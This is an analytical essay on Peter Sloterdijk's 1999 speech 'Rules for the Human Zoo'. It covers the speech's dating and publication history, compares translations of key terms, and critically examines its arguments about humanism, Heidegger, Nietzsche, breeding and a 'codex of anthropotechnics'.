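# Peter Sloterdijk's "Rules for the Human Zoo": the argument of the 1999 speech and how it has been read

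## The speech, its published versions and the letter it answers

"Regeln für den Menschenpark" (in English "Rules for the Human Zoo" or "Rules for the Human Park") is a speech that the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk gave in July 1999 at Schloss Elmau, a castle and conference venue in Bavaria, and published that autumn. Sloterdijk argues that European humanism was always a project for taming people by having them read the right books, and that books no longer hold modern societies together well enough to do this. Meanwhile, genetic technology is reviving a question he traces back to Plato, that of who decides what kind of people there will be. He says that people will have to draw up a "codex of anthropotechnics", a set of rules for the techniques by which human beings produce and alter human beings, but he does not draft one. The text fills about fifty pages of a small paperback, and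 he presents it as a reply to Martin Heidegger's "Letter on Humanism" of 1946.

Sloterdijk, born in 1947, trained in literary studies and became famous with *Critique of Cynical Reason* (1983), a bestseller about people who see through their society's ideals but carry on as before. When he spoke at Elmau, he was partway through *Spheres*, a three-volume history of humankind told through the spaces people inhabit together; the first two volumes came out in 1998 and 1999. Thies (1999) points out in *Die Sloterdijk-Debatte*, a talk to colleagues at Rostock that December, that many ideas in the speech also appear in Sloterdijk's books.

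Marques (2002), in *Sobre as Regras para o parque humano de Peter Sloterdijk*, outlines the text by the page numbers of the 1999 book. Humanism as a kind of correspondence between friends takes up pages 7 to 20, Heidegger 20 to 37, Nietzsche 37 to 47 and Plato's dialogue *Statesman* 47 to 56, followed by about a page of closing reflection. Genetic engineering, the subject that made the speech notorious, comes up only in a few sentences at the end of the pages on Nietzsche.

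### The text from 1997 to 2017

| Date | Version | Particulars |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 1997 | Lecture in Basel | First delivery |
| 17 July 1999 | Speech at Schloss Elmau | "Somewhat modified", by Sloterdijk's account |
| September 1999 | *Die Zeit* (Hamburg weekly) | First publication |
| October 1999 | Suhrkamp paperback | Sixteen notes and a postscript |
| 2001 | Reprint in *Nicht gerettet*, Sloterdijk's essays on Heidegger | Slight changes of style |
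| 2009 | "Rules for the Human Zoo", translated by Mary Varney Rorty | *Environment and Planning D: Society and Space* 27, pages 12–28 |
| 2017 | "Rules for the Human Park", translated by Ian Alexander Moore and Christopher Turner | In *Not Saved*, the English edition of *Nicht gerettet* |

Accounts disagree on three of these dates. The best source for the Basel lecture is Sloterdijk's own postscript to the 1999 book, also included in the Danish translation, *Regler for menneskeparken* (2001). He dates the lecture to 15 June 1997 and describes a literary matinee, part of a series on whether humanism still mattered. That day was a Sunday, which suits a matinee. Some accounts give 17 July 1997, which looks like the day and month of the Elmau speech attached to the wrong year.

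The Elmau symposium ran from 16 to 20 July 1999 under the title "Jenseits des Seins – Exodus from Being – Philosophie nach Heidegger" (the German phrases mean "beyond Being" and "philosophy after Heidegger"). Two Jerusalem institutes, the Van Leer Institute and the Franz Rosenzweig Center, were partners in the series. In his postscript, Sloterdijk gives the date of the speech only as "July". Holzleithner (2025), in *Der Weg zur liberalen Eugenik*, dates it to 17 July, as do Marques and Vásquez Rocca (2008), in *Peter Sloterdijk; Normas y disturbios en el parque humano*. Some sources give 20 July, perhaps because someone mistook the symposium's closing day for the day of the speech. The 17th is better supported, though none of the three cites a programme.

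Sources disagree on when *Die Zeit* published the text. Vásquez Rocca and the headnote to a Spanish translation, Sloterdijk's *Reglas para el Parque Humano* (1999), give the date as 10 September 1999, while other accounts give 16 September. The 10th was a Friday, and the issues that Thies cites from that month, those of 2, 9, 16 and 30 September, all fall on Thursdays, so 10 September is very unlikely to be the date of a printed issue. *Die Zeit* kept a webpage for the debate, according to *Flirting with fascism*, Andrew Fisher's report in the British journal *Radical Philosophy*, so the text may have appeared online on the 10th and in print on the 16th, but this is a guess.

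The text of the speech reached the public late. Van Tuinen (2011), in *Transgenous Philosophy*, says that Sloterdijk never meant it for publication and that pirate copies circulated before it was published. The first long attacks in the press appeared at the start of September, when most readers could not check them against the speech.

By his own account in the postscript, Sloterdijk changed the body of the text very little for print. The controversy had turned an unfinished essay into a document, he says, so he gave up his plan to develop it and made only minor corrections of style. He grants that readers who complained of gaps and shortcuts had a point.

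Holzleithner reports that the September publication left the speech unchanged but added footnotes. The book has sixteen, four of which Rorty's translation turns into references in the running text. Several cite works from 1998 and 1999, so they must have been written after the Basel speech. Some are ordinary scholarship, on the Golem legend or on the derivation of "glamour" from "grammar". Others guide how the reader interprets the passages that were under attack. Sloterdijk asks in the speech whether humanity might move to "prenatal selection", and in a note he offers a more general and much blander phrase, the manipulation of biological risks. He also quotes Plato on the voluntary herding of voluntary creatures, and complains in a note that interpreters such as Karl Popper tend to miss the word "voluntary", which appears twice. The book is therefore slightly more guarded than the speech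 the audience heard at Elmau.

The paperback, Sloterdijk's *Regeln für den Menschenpark* (1999), is a sixty-page special printing that went on sale on 24 October. A French translation by Olivier Mannoni followed in 2000, according to the Collège de France's *SLOTERDIJK Peter CV* (2023). Van Tuinen reports slight stylistic revisions in the 2001 reprint. Moore and Turner translate the volume that contains this reprint, so small differences between their English and Rorty's may come from changes in the German.

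Suhrkamp's rights list, *Peter Sloterdijk*, enters "Rules for the Human Zoo" under 2017. This is most likely the year of a reissue, although the list does not specify which edition. There is no sign of a new work. The entry mentions earlier Spanish, French, Japanese and other editions whose rights have become available again, and its blurb opens with the same sentence, in English, as the German blurb of the 1999 paperback. The list also gives 2017 for lectures that Sloterdijk delivered in Frankfurt in 1988.

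### Zoo, park, theme park

*Menschenpark* is Sloterdijk's own compound, and its literal translation is "human park". The German word *Park* is as mild as the English one. Sloterdijk lists city parks, national parks and eco-parks in the pages on Plato, among the places where people have to decide how to keep themselves. But he also says there that people since Plato have talked of the human community as a zoological park that is also a theme park. All three English versions of the title draw on that passage.

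"Zoo" is more vivid than "park" and emphasizes the keepers and the kept, which raises the question of who is in control. But a zoo has bars and its animals did not build it, whereas Sloterdijk insists that human beings put themselves in parks and look after themselves there. English readers may also think of the colonial exhibitions known as human zoos, which have nothing to do with the speech. "Theme park", the version in Radical Philosophy, suggests an artificial place and a hint of mass entertainment, but it loses the association with animals. "Park" allows all of these meanings but sounds a little flat.

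The dictionary translation of *Regeln* is "rules", and both published translations use it. Van Tuinen prefers "prescriptions", arguing that the German word has legal and medical overtones and that Sloterdijk belongs to a line running from Diogenes to Nietzsche in which the philosopher acts as a physician of culture. That is a fair point about Sloterdijk's work in general, but he uses the word in a plainer sense here when he says that what passes for thinking about politics is really a reflection on the rules for running human parks. These are closer to house rules than to a doctor's orders. "Prescriptions" is also awkward because Sloterdijk complains in the postscript that journalists turned his questions into prescriptions.

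### The letter of 1946

The book's subtitle, *Ein Antwortschreiben zu Heideggers Brief über den Humanismus*, means "a letter of reply to Heidegger's Letter on Humanism." Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) made his name with *Being and Time* in 1927. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and lost the right to teach after the war. His biographer Rüdiger Safranski describes the Heidegger of 1946 as an outcast who was cut off from the university, ill at ease in his house in Freiburg, and waiting for two sons still held prisoner in Russia. In this account, which Vásquez Rocca cites, Heidegger takes on the role of a sage on the mountain, with the crimes of National Socialism in mind but without reflecting on them openly.

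Heidegger was in that position when Jean Beaufret, a young French philosopher who had come to admire his work during the German occupation of France, asked him, *Comment redonner un sens au mot "Humanisme"?* (How can one give the word "humanism" a meaning again?). The question was a natural one just after the war, when Christians, Marxists and existentialists were all offering some version of humanism as the cure for what had happened. Jean-Paul Sartre had recently claimed the word for existentialism. Heidegger wrote his answer in the autumn of 1946 and published it in 1947. He doubted that the word was worth keeping because, in his view, humanists of every kind had set the human essence too low.

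Holzleithner sees the Letter as also marking Heidegger's return to public life as a philosopher. Heidegger's opponents went further and saw a clever attempt to rehabilitate himself by using a French admirer. Sloterdijk repeats this suspicion in the speech and grants that it sounds weighty, but thinks it misses what was interesting about the Letter, which is that a man unsure whether he had any friends left was writing to a foreigner in the hope that a well-disposed reader still existed somewhere. Sloterdijk needs this detail because he goes on to describe humanism as a long chain of letters to unknown friends.

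Two of Heidegger's terms matter most in what follows. The first is Being (*Sein*). A jug, a mountain and a person are all beings, that is, particular things that are. Being is that by which anything is, or shows itself, at all, and is not itself a being. Heidegger repeatedly charged that Western philosophers had examined beings of every sort but forgotten to ask about Being. The distinction matters in his answer to Sartre, who had written that we are on a plane where there are only human beings. Heidegger's correction, which van Tuinen quotes, was that we are on a plane where there is principally Being.

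The second term is the Clearing (*Lichtung*), the ordinary German word for a gap among the trees of a forest, where there is room and light to see what is there. Heidegger uses it as an image for the openness in which things can appear to human beings as what they are. He writes that "world" is the clearing of Being, and that human beings stand out into it, which is why he spells existence "Ek-sistenz", a standing-out. They find themselves in this openness without having made or chosen it. Sloterdijk's most technical proposal in the speech starts here. He wants to ask through what natural and social history creatures of a certain kind came to have a world in this sense. Heidegger would have regarded that as the wrong kind of question, because answering it means explaining Being by way of beings. Sloterdijk acknowledges this and describes his proposal as a partial reversal of Heidegger's order.

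### Taming, breeding, selection

Sloterdijk uses two terms from animal husbandry to describe what people do to one another in the history he has in mind. *Zähmung*, taming, means restraining people's violent impulses through upbringing, reading, housing and custom. *Züchtung*, breeding, means shaping what kind of people come to exist, by whatever means. Marques locates the step from taming to breeding in Sloterdijk's account of Nietzsche, who saw the making of modern, harmless people as more than taming.

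Breeders use the word *Züchtung* (breeding) for cattle and roses without embarrassment, but applied to people it recalls the Nazis' racial breeding programme. *Selektion* has worse associations, because it was the word used at Auschwitz when SS doctors on the railway platform divided new arrivals into those who would work and those who would die at once. The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat wrote in *Die Zeit* that he could not help thinking of that platform when he came across the word in the speech. He asked, "Is that only my problem?" (Radical Philosophy's translation), and added that German has plenty of other words for the same thing.

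Sloterdijk's phrase "prenatal selection" can be defended, since, as he notes in the postscript, such selection already existed in the form of a legal right to abortion on medical grounds. That defence doesn't extend to his puns on *Lesen* and *Auslesen* (reading and selecting) and on *Lektionen* and *Selektionen* (lessons and selections), which Thies remarks some readers may find hard to take. Clinical usage didn't require these puns. Sloterdijk wanted them to suggest that schooling had always sorted people as well as taught them, and for this he chose *Selektion*, the word used in the Nazi camps for choosing which prisoners to kill.

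*Anthropotechnik* (anthropotechnics) has no such past. Rorty's translation has "anthropotechnology", which may suggest laboratories. Sloterdijk's word is broader. He applies it to the royal art in Plato's *Statesman*, where a ruler, using no equipment, combines brave and level-headed people into a well-balanced city. In the 1999 speech the word refers chiefly to what some people do to others, whereas in *You Must Change Your Life* (2009) he uses it mainly for the exercise and practice by which people work on themselves.

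## Two answers to what tames people: classical humanism and Heidegger

Sloterdijk opens the speech with a remark by the German novelist Jean Paul (1763–1825) that books are thick letters to friends, and he treats it as a definition of humanism. Unlike most letter writers, an author doesn't know who the readers will be, and those who will like the book best may not be alive yet. On this account, philosophy has lasted for more than 2,500 years because philosophers wrote about love and friendship in a way that made strangers want to join in. Each generation copied the letters and passed them on, mistakes included, a process Sloterdijk compares to a chain letter. He suspects the mistakes helped, because they drew in copyists and interpreters.

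Rome was the most important link in the transmission of Greek philosophy. The Greek authors did not know that Romans would one day read them. Reaching Roman readers required portable scrolls, Greek teachers to help the Romans understand the texts, and Romans who cared enough to try. Otherwise, Sloterdijk says, there would have been no humanism and no later philosophy in the modern languages, including his own lecture in German.

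A circle of friends also leaves people out. For most of history few people could read, and the rest often took literacy for a kind of sorcery. Sloterdijk finds the fantasy of a club at the heart of humanism, a dream of solidarity among those chosen to be able to read. In the nineteenth century the nation-states took over the club and made membership compulsory. Young men had to serve in the army and young people of both sexes had to read the national classics, and Sloterdijk treats the two duties as a pair. He describes a nation as a reading public that was supposed to become a league of friends by reading the same books. He dates the heyday of this arrangement from 1789 to 1945, when schoolteachers and philologists had real power because they knew which authors belonged on the list of classics.

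### The book against the amphitheatre

Friendship doesn't explain why humanists expected reading to make people humane, so Sloterdijk looks at what they opposed. He says they wanted to bring people back from barbarism, and their calls grew louder in periods that had just seen a lot of it. Their unspoken thesis, in Rorty's translation, was that "reading the right books calms the inner beast". The German, *Richtige Lektüre macht zahm* ("the right reading makes tame"), doesn't mention a beast. Rorty's wording suggests that each person is born with a wild core. Sloterdijk's humanists believe only that people are animals under influence, restrained by some influences and let loose by others, so their behavior depends on which ones reach them.

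His example is Rome in the age of Cicero and under the emperors. The Romans built amphitheatres around the Mediterranean and staged animal hunts, fights to the death and executions in them. Sloterdijk calls this the most successful mass-media network of the ancient world. Under the emperors it became a routine technique of rule, the circuses in the poet Juvenal's "bread and circuses". Books were the rival medium. A reader sits still, is patient and keeps some distance from what is on the page, while a spectator gets swept along by the roaring crowd. What educated Romans called *humanitas* therefore included rejecting the arena. On this view, humanism was one side in a contest between media and cannot be understood without knowing the other.

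Sloterdijk imagines a humanist who strays into the stadium, shouts with the rest, and goes home ashamed, ready to admit that nothing human is alien to him. People usually quote that line, from the playwright Terence, as a generous sentiment, but the humanist uses it to confess that the crowd's excitement can infect him too. He has learned that being humane means choosing the media that tame people and giving up the ones that disinhibit them.

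This is the most persuasive part of the argument for humanism, and it makes the subject seem less cosy. But Sloterdijk does not address a weakness in it, which is that the man in the scene has read the right books and shouts anyway. The arena also reached the masses, whereas books reached the few who could read, so the two media were hardly competing for the same people. The example is better evidence of how an educated minority saw itself than of how reading affected Romans.

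### Radio, television and the "postliterary" society

Sloterdijk says the national version of humanism is over because writing inspiring love letters to a nation of friends, however skilfully, is no longer enough to connect the inhabitants of a mass society. He attributes this to new media, not lazy pupils. Radio after 1918, television after 1945 and now computer networks have given life together a new basis, which he calls postliterary and therefore posthumanist. For listeners who find "post" too dramatic, he offers "marginal" instead, meaning that large modern societies produce their political and cultural unity only marginally through literature. People still write and read it, but as a subculture.

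Humanism had one late revival after 1945, when many Europeans wanted to leave the horrors of the war behind and return to a peaceful society of readers. They went back to the Roman classics and the Bible, alongside Goethe and Schiller. Sloterdijk jokes that it was as if a Goethe Youth could make everyone forget the Hitler Youth. He understands why they did it, but thinks they were deceiving themselves about how much the classics could do.

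Sloterdijk says anyone can easily show that modern societies rest on a postliterary footing, but he doesn't show it himself. He gives no figures for how many people read, what they read or how they behaved afterwards, and he names no country where a school canon once held people together and then ceased to. The weaker version of his claim, that literature now plays only a "marginal" part in holding societies together, is still plausible. Television gives millions of people something in common, which reading lists rarely did, and states no longer use authors like Goethe to reach their whole population.

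The media argument bears only on whether books hold a nation together, not on whether they make a person gentle. Television may have replaced the canon as the thing compatriots share without weakening a book's effect on its reader. Sloterdijk's own dates make it doubtful that reading ever did much to tame people. The period from 1789 to 1945 includes the Napoleonic wars and both world wars, and Germany, the country of Goethe and the classical grammar school, ended it under Hitler. Sloterdijk himself calls the period an age of armed and well-read humanity. A defender could say that things would have been worse without the reading, but the speech offers no way to check this. Sloterdijk can fairly present the taming thesis as what humanists believed. But when he later says that humanism failed as a school for taming people, he assumes that it once worked, and he has shown only that it taught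 a set of books.

### Heidegger's case against the rational animal

Heidegger wrote the *Letter on "Humanism"* after that failure. He tells Beaufret that his question assumes a wish to keep the word "humanism" and adds, "I wonder whether that is necessary." Sloterdijk enjoys the malice of this reply, in which Heidegger, like Socrates, shows a pupil the wrong answer hidden in his question. As Sloterdijk explains the motive, Heidegger saw no sense in offering humanism as the cure when the catastrophe had just revealed that human beings, with their habit of exalting themselves, were the problem.

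The habit goes back to the old definition of the human being as *animal rationale*, the rational animal, which starts with an animal and adds a distinguishing feature. Heidegger objects in the *Letter* that no added feature is enough to define the human being. One can add a soul to the body, a mind to the soul and a personality to that, and still have described only an animal. This leaves out that human beings stand in the Clearing. He thinks that reason depends on this openness and so can't explain it. He even says that the human body is "something essentially other than an animal organism". He accepts that physiologists can study it as an organism and doesn't dispute their results, but he denies that those results show what a human being is.

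This is also why Heidegger counts doctrines as different as Christianity, Marxism and existentialism as humanisms. Each settles what a human being is before asking the question properly. For the Christian it is a child of God, for the Marxist a social being, and for Sartre a being that first exists and then makes itself into something. *Thinking Against Humanism* (Wearing, 2024) describes their common fault as an unexamined interpretation of the human being inherited from metaphysics. Sartre's case must have especially galled Heidegger, because Sartre's slogan, "existence precedes essence", paraphrased *Being and Time*.

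The Heidegger scholar Andrew Mitchell notes in an outline of the *Letter* that Heidegger reaches these three through a short history, in which the Romans take over the late Greek idea of education and the Renaissance takes it over from them. Sloterdijk's account of Greek letters arriving in Italy follows the history Heidegger had already sketched, though Sloterdijk is much warmer about the Romans.

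In place of the rational animal, Heidegger describes the human being as the "shepherd of Being", his best-known phrase. Sloterdijk explains it with a pun on the German verb *hüten*, which covers both tending a flock and keeping to one's bed. People keep Being as a shepherd keeps his flock, not as a sick man keeps his bed. There are no animals in this flock. The shepherd's work is to attend calmly to the world as something open, and Being appoints him to it. Heidegger also calls language the "house of Being". People live in it, and it is not primarily a tool for making themselves understood or for taming one another.

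In the speech, Heidegger's position is strongest as a diagnosis of the twentieth century. Humanists put the human being at the centre and wanted it strong, and on this view such a doctrine is easily used to justify any cruelty committed for the good of humanity. Bolshevism, fascism and Americanism then look like three bids for world domination by people who put themselves at the centre, with fascism using less humanitarian language than the other two. Someone who felt like a neighbour of Being rather than the owner of everything would have less reason to make such a bid.

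### Checking the paraphrase

Sloterdijk correctly reports Heidegger's main point, that humanism "does not set the humanitas of the human being high enough", as the *Letter* puts it, but he changes the tone. He has Heidegger demanding that philosophers give up the "rational animal" as their oldest and most pernicious habit, and pictures him as an angry angel standing between human and beast with a drawn sword. Heidegger writes that the humanist definitions "are not declared false and thrust aside", but that they fall short of the dignity they were meant to express. Elsewhere he says more severely that every version of humanism passes over the human essence, so Sloterdijk's image exaggerates a real harshness in Heidegger.

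Sloterdijk's account of fascism is more doubtful. He writes that from Heidegger's standpoint it was a synthesis of humanism and bestiality, restraint and disinhibition at once. Those terms are Sloterdijk's own, carried over from his discussion of the amphitheatre. Wearing attributes a simpler view to the later Heidegger, who came to see National Socialism as one more devastating consequence of the technological age.

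### A tamer human, and nowhere to live

Sloterdijk first objects that Heidegger asks too much of people. Heidegger wants them to wait in silence for what Being will give them to say, which takes more self-restraint than sitting still to read a classic in school, or than any other education has required. He rejects humanism but keeps its main function, which is to make people attentive to someone else's word. Sloterdijk mocks this by describing Being as the only author of all the letters that matter and Heidegger as its self-appointed secretary.

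Heidegger's text supports the listening and friendship in this reading, but not the taming. He says that thinking "listens to being", and on the same page he explains that to embrace a person or thing in its essence is to love it. But it is hard to see how listening to Being would restrain anyone from violence. Wearing remarks on the striking absence of specific moral prescriptions in Heidegger's philosophy, and argues that the *Letter* leaves its readers without the means to resist inhumanity in the ordinary moral sense. If that is right, Sloterdijk is too generous, because a person could listen to Being attentively and still learn nothing about how to treat other people.

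Such people could not form a society either. A nation of readers shared a list of classics, but no one can draw up a public canon of hints from Being. Sloterdijk suggests, deadpan, that Heidegger's collected works could serve for the time being. Without a canon, Heidegger's listeners remain an invisible church of scattered individuals, each listening alone. They cannot do what Sloterdijk is asking about, which is to hold large populations together and keep them from violence against each other, though one could call the complaint unfair because Heidegger never promised a constitution.

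### How the Clearing came about

Sloterdijk objects that Heidegger resolutely ignored the history of the Clearing, and the rest of the speech builds on this objection. Sloterdijk sketches that history in two parts, a natural history of how an animal became open to a world and a social history of taming.

In Sloterdijk's account, human young were born earlier and earlier in their development over the long prehistory of the species, and so less and less finished as animals. He also mentions neoteny, the keeping of juvenile traits into adult life. Unlike other animals, the human infant is not fitted to any particular surroundings, and one could even call the human being the creature that failed at being an animal. Because of this failure, humans dropped out of a fixed environment and acquired a world in Heidegger's sense.

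Sloterdijk says that such exposure would only have produced psychotic animals if humans had not moved into language at the same time. He reads the "house of Being" this way: languages made it bearable to be out in the open because they let people feel at home there.

Once speaking people settled in larger groups, they lived in houses with walls, which began to tame them as well. They started taming animals at the same time, and went on to train and breed them. Sloterdijk calls the shared life of humans and domestic animals a monstrous cohabitation, and complains that philosophers have hardly dared to ask what it has to do with them. He suggests, more lightly, that theory might count as a kind of housework, because the ancients understood it as calm contemplation, which resembles looking out of a window. In his view, even Heidegger's famous walks along field paths are those of a man who has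 a house.

The Clearing is also a battlefield, a place of decision and selection. In Rorty's English translation, the decision is about who gets to live in the houses. In the Danish translation, where houses stand, someone must decide what is to become of the people who live in them. The Danish fits the argument much better, because Rorty's version describes a dispute over property, while Sloterdijk means that a way of housing people, kept up for long enough, produces a certain kind of person, and that builders with different kinds in mind will fight over it. He finds this idea in Nietzsche, whose Zarathustra walks past a row of small new houses and draws conclusions about the occupants. Sloterdijk later gave the theme its own essay, *Die Domestikation des Seins* ("The Domestication of Being"), which the blog Aphelis recommends as an introduction to his theory of space.

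Heidegger had rejected this kind of account in advance. In the *Letter* he says that the task is to think the essence of the human being, "not merely to give accounts of the nature and history of his constitution". He argues that someone can compare human beings with beasts, and find something animal in them, only because humans and beasts already show themselves to that person as what they are. The biologist is therefore already standing in the Clearing while explaining it. This is a serious reply, and Sloterdijk doesn't refute it. The fact that there were once no human beings and now there are supports him, since something must have happened in between. An account of early birth and settled life can describe the conditions under which creatures with a world appeared. It may or may not also explain what having a world consists in, and Sloterdijk's few paragraphs don't address that question.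 His sketch is also thin as natural history, with no dates and no comparison with other species.

If houses, animals and habits formed people long before anyone made them read Cicero, then schooling was only one influence among several, and perhaps a late and weak one. Sloterdijk grants that Heidegger's talk of shepherds now sounds embarrassing and awkward. (Rorty's English translation has "leftist" instead of "awkward", apparently a mistranslation of the German *linkisch*, "clumsy".) But he credits it with raising the question of the age: what still tames human beings, when humanism has failed as the school that was meant to do it? He says that people's efforts to tame themselves have mostly ended in their seizing power over everything else, and that after all the experiments in education it is still unclear who is educating whom, and for what. He then asks whether anyone can still pose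 the question competently in terms of taming and education alone.

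## Sloterdijk's answer: breeding, Plato's statesman and a codex of anthropotechnics

Sloterdijk thinks nobody can, and he turns to Friedrich Nietzsche for what is missing. In the third part of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85), the prophet Zarathustra returns from his travels and wants to know whether people have grown or shrunk. The doors of the new houses are so low that someone like him would have to stoop to enter, and he decides that everything has become smaller. He blames what people teach about happiness and virtue. Above all, they want nobody to hurt them, and they call whatever makes them modest and tame a virtue. He says this virtue has turned the wolf into a dog and man into man's best domestic animal.

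Sloterdijk finds a theory of breeding in this. Humanists take people as they are and then train them, trusting that reading makes people sit still and that sitting still calms them. Nietzsche, who in Sloterdijk's view read Darwin as attentively as St Paul, suspects that people had already bred themselves small before this training began, through a clever combination of ethics and genetics. He sees danger in breeding people to be harmless.

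Two translations contradict each other at this point. In Olivier Mannoni's French version, *Règles pour le parc humain*, Sloterdijk says that only humanist means could have produced such tame people. In Rorty's 2009 English version, he says that humanist means alone could not have done it. Rorty must be right, because Sloterdijk goes on to say that the idea of humans as breeders of humans breaks open the humanist's whole horizon, which it would not do if teachers had tamed people by themselves.

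Zarathustra's speech is weak evidence for Sloterdijk's reading. Zarathustra blames a doctrine, which people pass on by teaching, and says nothing about heredity. "Genetics" is Sloterdijk's word, and nobody used it for the study of heredity until the twentieth century. But the reading is fair to Nietzsche, who held the view elsewhere. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) he writes of breeding a tame domestic animal out of the beast of prey "man", and in *Twilight of the Idols* he distinguishes taming from breeding and complains that moralists have called both improvement.

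### Breeding without a breeder

In Sloterdijk's account, Nietzsche wanted to expose priests and teachers as breeders who had held a monopoly while posing as friends of humanity. Then rival breeders with rival programmes could fight openly. Nietzsche expected the basic conflict of the future to be between those who would breed people smaller and those who would breed them greater. Sloterdijk also calls the two sides humanists and superhumanists. He adds that the *Übermensch* (superman) was never a licence for brutality, and that only the bad, booted readers of the 1930s took it as one.

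Sloterdijk shares Nietzsche's suspicion but thinks he went too far in blaming a conspiracy of clergymen. He also thinks Nietzsche underestimated the time breeding would take, as if a few generations under priests could turn wolves into dogs and primitive men into professors at Basel, where Nietzsche himself had taught. In his view, the worse mistake was to assume that anyone had planned it. Sloterdijk prefers to think of "a breeding without breeder", a drift in biology and culture that nobody directs. He says even Zarathustra may have been the mask of a philosophical hysteria that has permanently lost its power to infect. He still holds that taming and breeding are entangled, and that people have begun to notice that humans produce one another.

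This lets him answer an objection from Holzleithner, who asks who could have forced people to settle in houses in the first place, and points to a changing climate rather than a ruling elite. Sloterdijk needs no elite to explain settlement. But on a farm, breeding means that someone decides which animals will mate. Without that person, "breeding" comes close to meaning evolution under conditions that people happen to have made, and it is no longer obvious what this has in common with deliberate choices in a clinic. The rest of the speech depends on the two being stages of one process, which Sloterdijk asserts without argument.

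### Reading and selecting

His evidence for the earlier stage is literacy. He says that reading did a great deal to form people, but that selection was always at work too, as the power behind the power. He argues that lessons and selections (*Lektionen* and *Selektionen*) are more closely connected than cultural historians have been willing to consider. He admits that nobody can yet reconstruct precisely how reading (*Lesen*) and selecting (*Auslesen*) are linked, but insists that the link is more than a hunch.

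The puns have some basis in etymology. *Lesen* used to mean gathering or picking, as it still does in *Weinlese*, the grape harvest, and *auslesen* means to pick out. *Lektion* and *Selektion* both go back to the Latin *legere*, which could mean to gather or to read. In *For Love of the Game* (2000), a conference paper she gave nine years before her translation appeared, Rorty admits that she likes puns and suspects that the thesis of the speech came almost entirely from these. She offers "reading" and "breeding" as the English equivalent. The two words rhyme but have no common root, so an English reader loses even the small support that etymology gives the German puns.

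Mannoni downplays the wordplay. He often translates *Auslese* as selection "par anthologie", as if the subject were the choice of texts, and he says in his translator's note that *Selektion* occurs only twice, once in "prenatal selection" and once in the pun. That count leaves out the passage on the codex, where people move to the active side of selection and hold a *Selektionsmacht*, a power to select.

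Sloterdijk argues that until nearly everyone could read, writing divided the literate from the illiterate almost as rigidly as species are divided from each other. The people of historical times could be defined, he says, as animals of whom some could read and write and others couldn't. From there he sees only a step, though a bold one, to the idea that some human beings breed their own kind while others are bred. He finds a similar idea in Zarathustra's remark that a few of the people in the small houses will, while most are only willed.

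That step needs much more argument than he gives it. Literacy certainly sorted people, since judges and bishops had to be able to read. But sorting people into occupations changes what kind of people are born only if it also affects who has children with whom, and Sloterdijk says nothing about that. In medieval Europe, much of the reading class consisted of clergy who had promised not to have children, so literacy probably didn't breed readers there.

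### The steps to the codex

The passage on the codex takes up less than a page. In it Sloterdijk argues that in a technical age people increasingly find themselves doing the selecting, even if they never sought the role. The power makes them uneasy, and some will soon claim innocence by refusing to use it. But once people know how to do something, he argues, they look bad if they leave it to God, chance or others, as their ancestors did when they had no alternative. Mere refusal also tends to fail because nothing comes of it. He concludes that people will probably have to take on the role actively and formulate a codex of anthropotechnics.

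He adds that such a codex would change the meaning of humanism in retrospect. It would record that *humanitas* includes more than friendship between human beings, because human beings are also a *höhere Gewalt* for one another. The phrase means "higher power", as Rorty translates it, but it is also the ordinary German term in contract law for an act of God, such as a flood or earthquake, for which nobody is liable. Mannoni conveys this legal sense with the Latin *vis maior*. Sloterdijk means that people now cause what they used to put down to fate, and somebody may have to answer for it.

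Sloterdijk's step about refusal is sound in one kind of case, such as when a couple decline an available test during pregnancy. They have made a decision, whatever they call it. But it doesn't follow that every refusal is sterile. A country that forbids a technique has refused to use a power and has also written a rule, so Sloterdijk's contrast between refusing and drawing up a codex fails. Rorty mentions that UNESCO and the Council of Europe were already drafting rules on genetics and human rights. Sloterdijk's argument doesn't show that a good codex would permit more than it forbade.

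Rorty also finds two codices in the speech, a descriptive one in which geneticists record the effects of each genetic change, and a normative one that sets out what anyone may do with that knowledge. She wonders whether Sloterdijk confused the two and mistook knowing what is possible for deciding what is allowed. The normative sense fits the passage better, because Sloterdijk speaks of formulating a codex, and people formulate rules but discover facts about genes. Her other objection is harder to answer. Sloterdijk speaks of humanity taming itself, and she replies, "I will not engineer myself." Some people will engineer others. Sloterdijk concedes this when he describes human beings as a higher power for human beings, but he never asks who would write the codex or whether those subject to it would have a say.

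### What he asserts and what he asks

Sloterdijk says that people have acquired a power of selection and that the coming ages will be periods of decision about the politics of the species. These periods will show whether humanity, or its main cultural groups, can at least revive effective methods of self-taming. He thinks the old contest between taming and brutalizing media continues, and that any success in taming would be welcome against what he calls an unprecedented wave of disinhibition.

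Sloterdijk raises genetics only after this. He asks whether long-term development will lead to a genetic reform of the characteristics of the species, whether a future anthropotechnology will advance as far as the explicit planning of traits, and whether humanity will be able to switch, across the whole species, from *Geburtenfatalismus* (birth fatalism) to optional birth and prenatal selection. He does not answer these questions, but says that in them the evolutionary horizon begins to clear before us.

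So he doesn't recommend any of it, but the German wording of his questions gives readers some grounds for thinking he was in favour. "Reform" implies improvement, "fatalism" implies an attitude one ought to give up, and asking whether humanity will be *able* to make the switch treats the switch as an achievement. According to Holzleithner, the historian Herwig Gottwald objected that Sloterdijk used terms such as *Geburtenfatalismus* as if they belonged to normal speech and never explained them.

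English readers had more, because Rorty's two versions shift several of the decisive words.

| German | Literal sense | Rorty's draft, 2000 | Rorty's translation, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *willentlich* | (without) deliberately pushing oneself into the selector's role | "without willingly having to have been forced" | people take the role on willingly |
| *Macht der Wahl* | power of choice | "power of the vote" | "power of the vote" |
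| *künftige Anthropotechnologie* | future anthropotechnology | "future" | "present" |
| *Geburtenfatalismus* | fatalism about births | "birth defects" | "birth fatalities" |
| *optionale Geburt* | optional birth | "optimal births" | "optimal births" |

The most damaging error is "optimal" for "optional". An optional birth is one that somebody could have decided against, on grounds the phrase leaves open, whereas an optimal birth requires a standard of the best child and an intention to meet it, which is a breeding programme. The German text that Holzleithner quotes has *optionalen*, Mannoni translates it as "naissance optionnelle", and Marques has "nascimento escolhido", a chosen birth. The same error also appears in German, where Holzleithner quotes the journalist Reinhard Mohr as accusing Sloterdijk of promoting "optimale Geburt".

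*Geburtenfatalismus* means accepting whatever children are born. Rorty first translated it as if it referred to disabilities and then, in 2009, as if it referred to deaths, which makes Sloterdijk seem to ask whether humanity can replace dead babies with perfect ones. She also changed "future" to "present", which suggests that the planning of traits is already under way.

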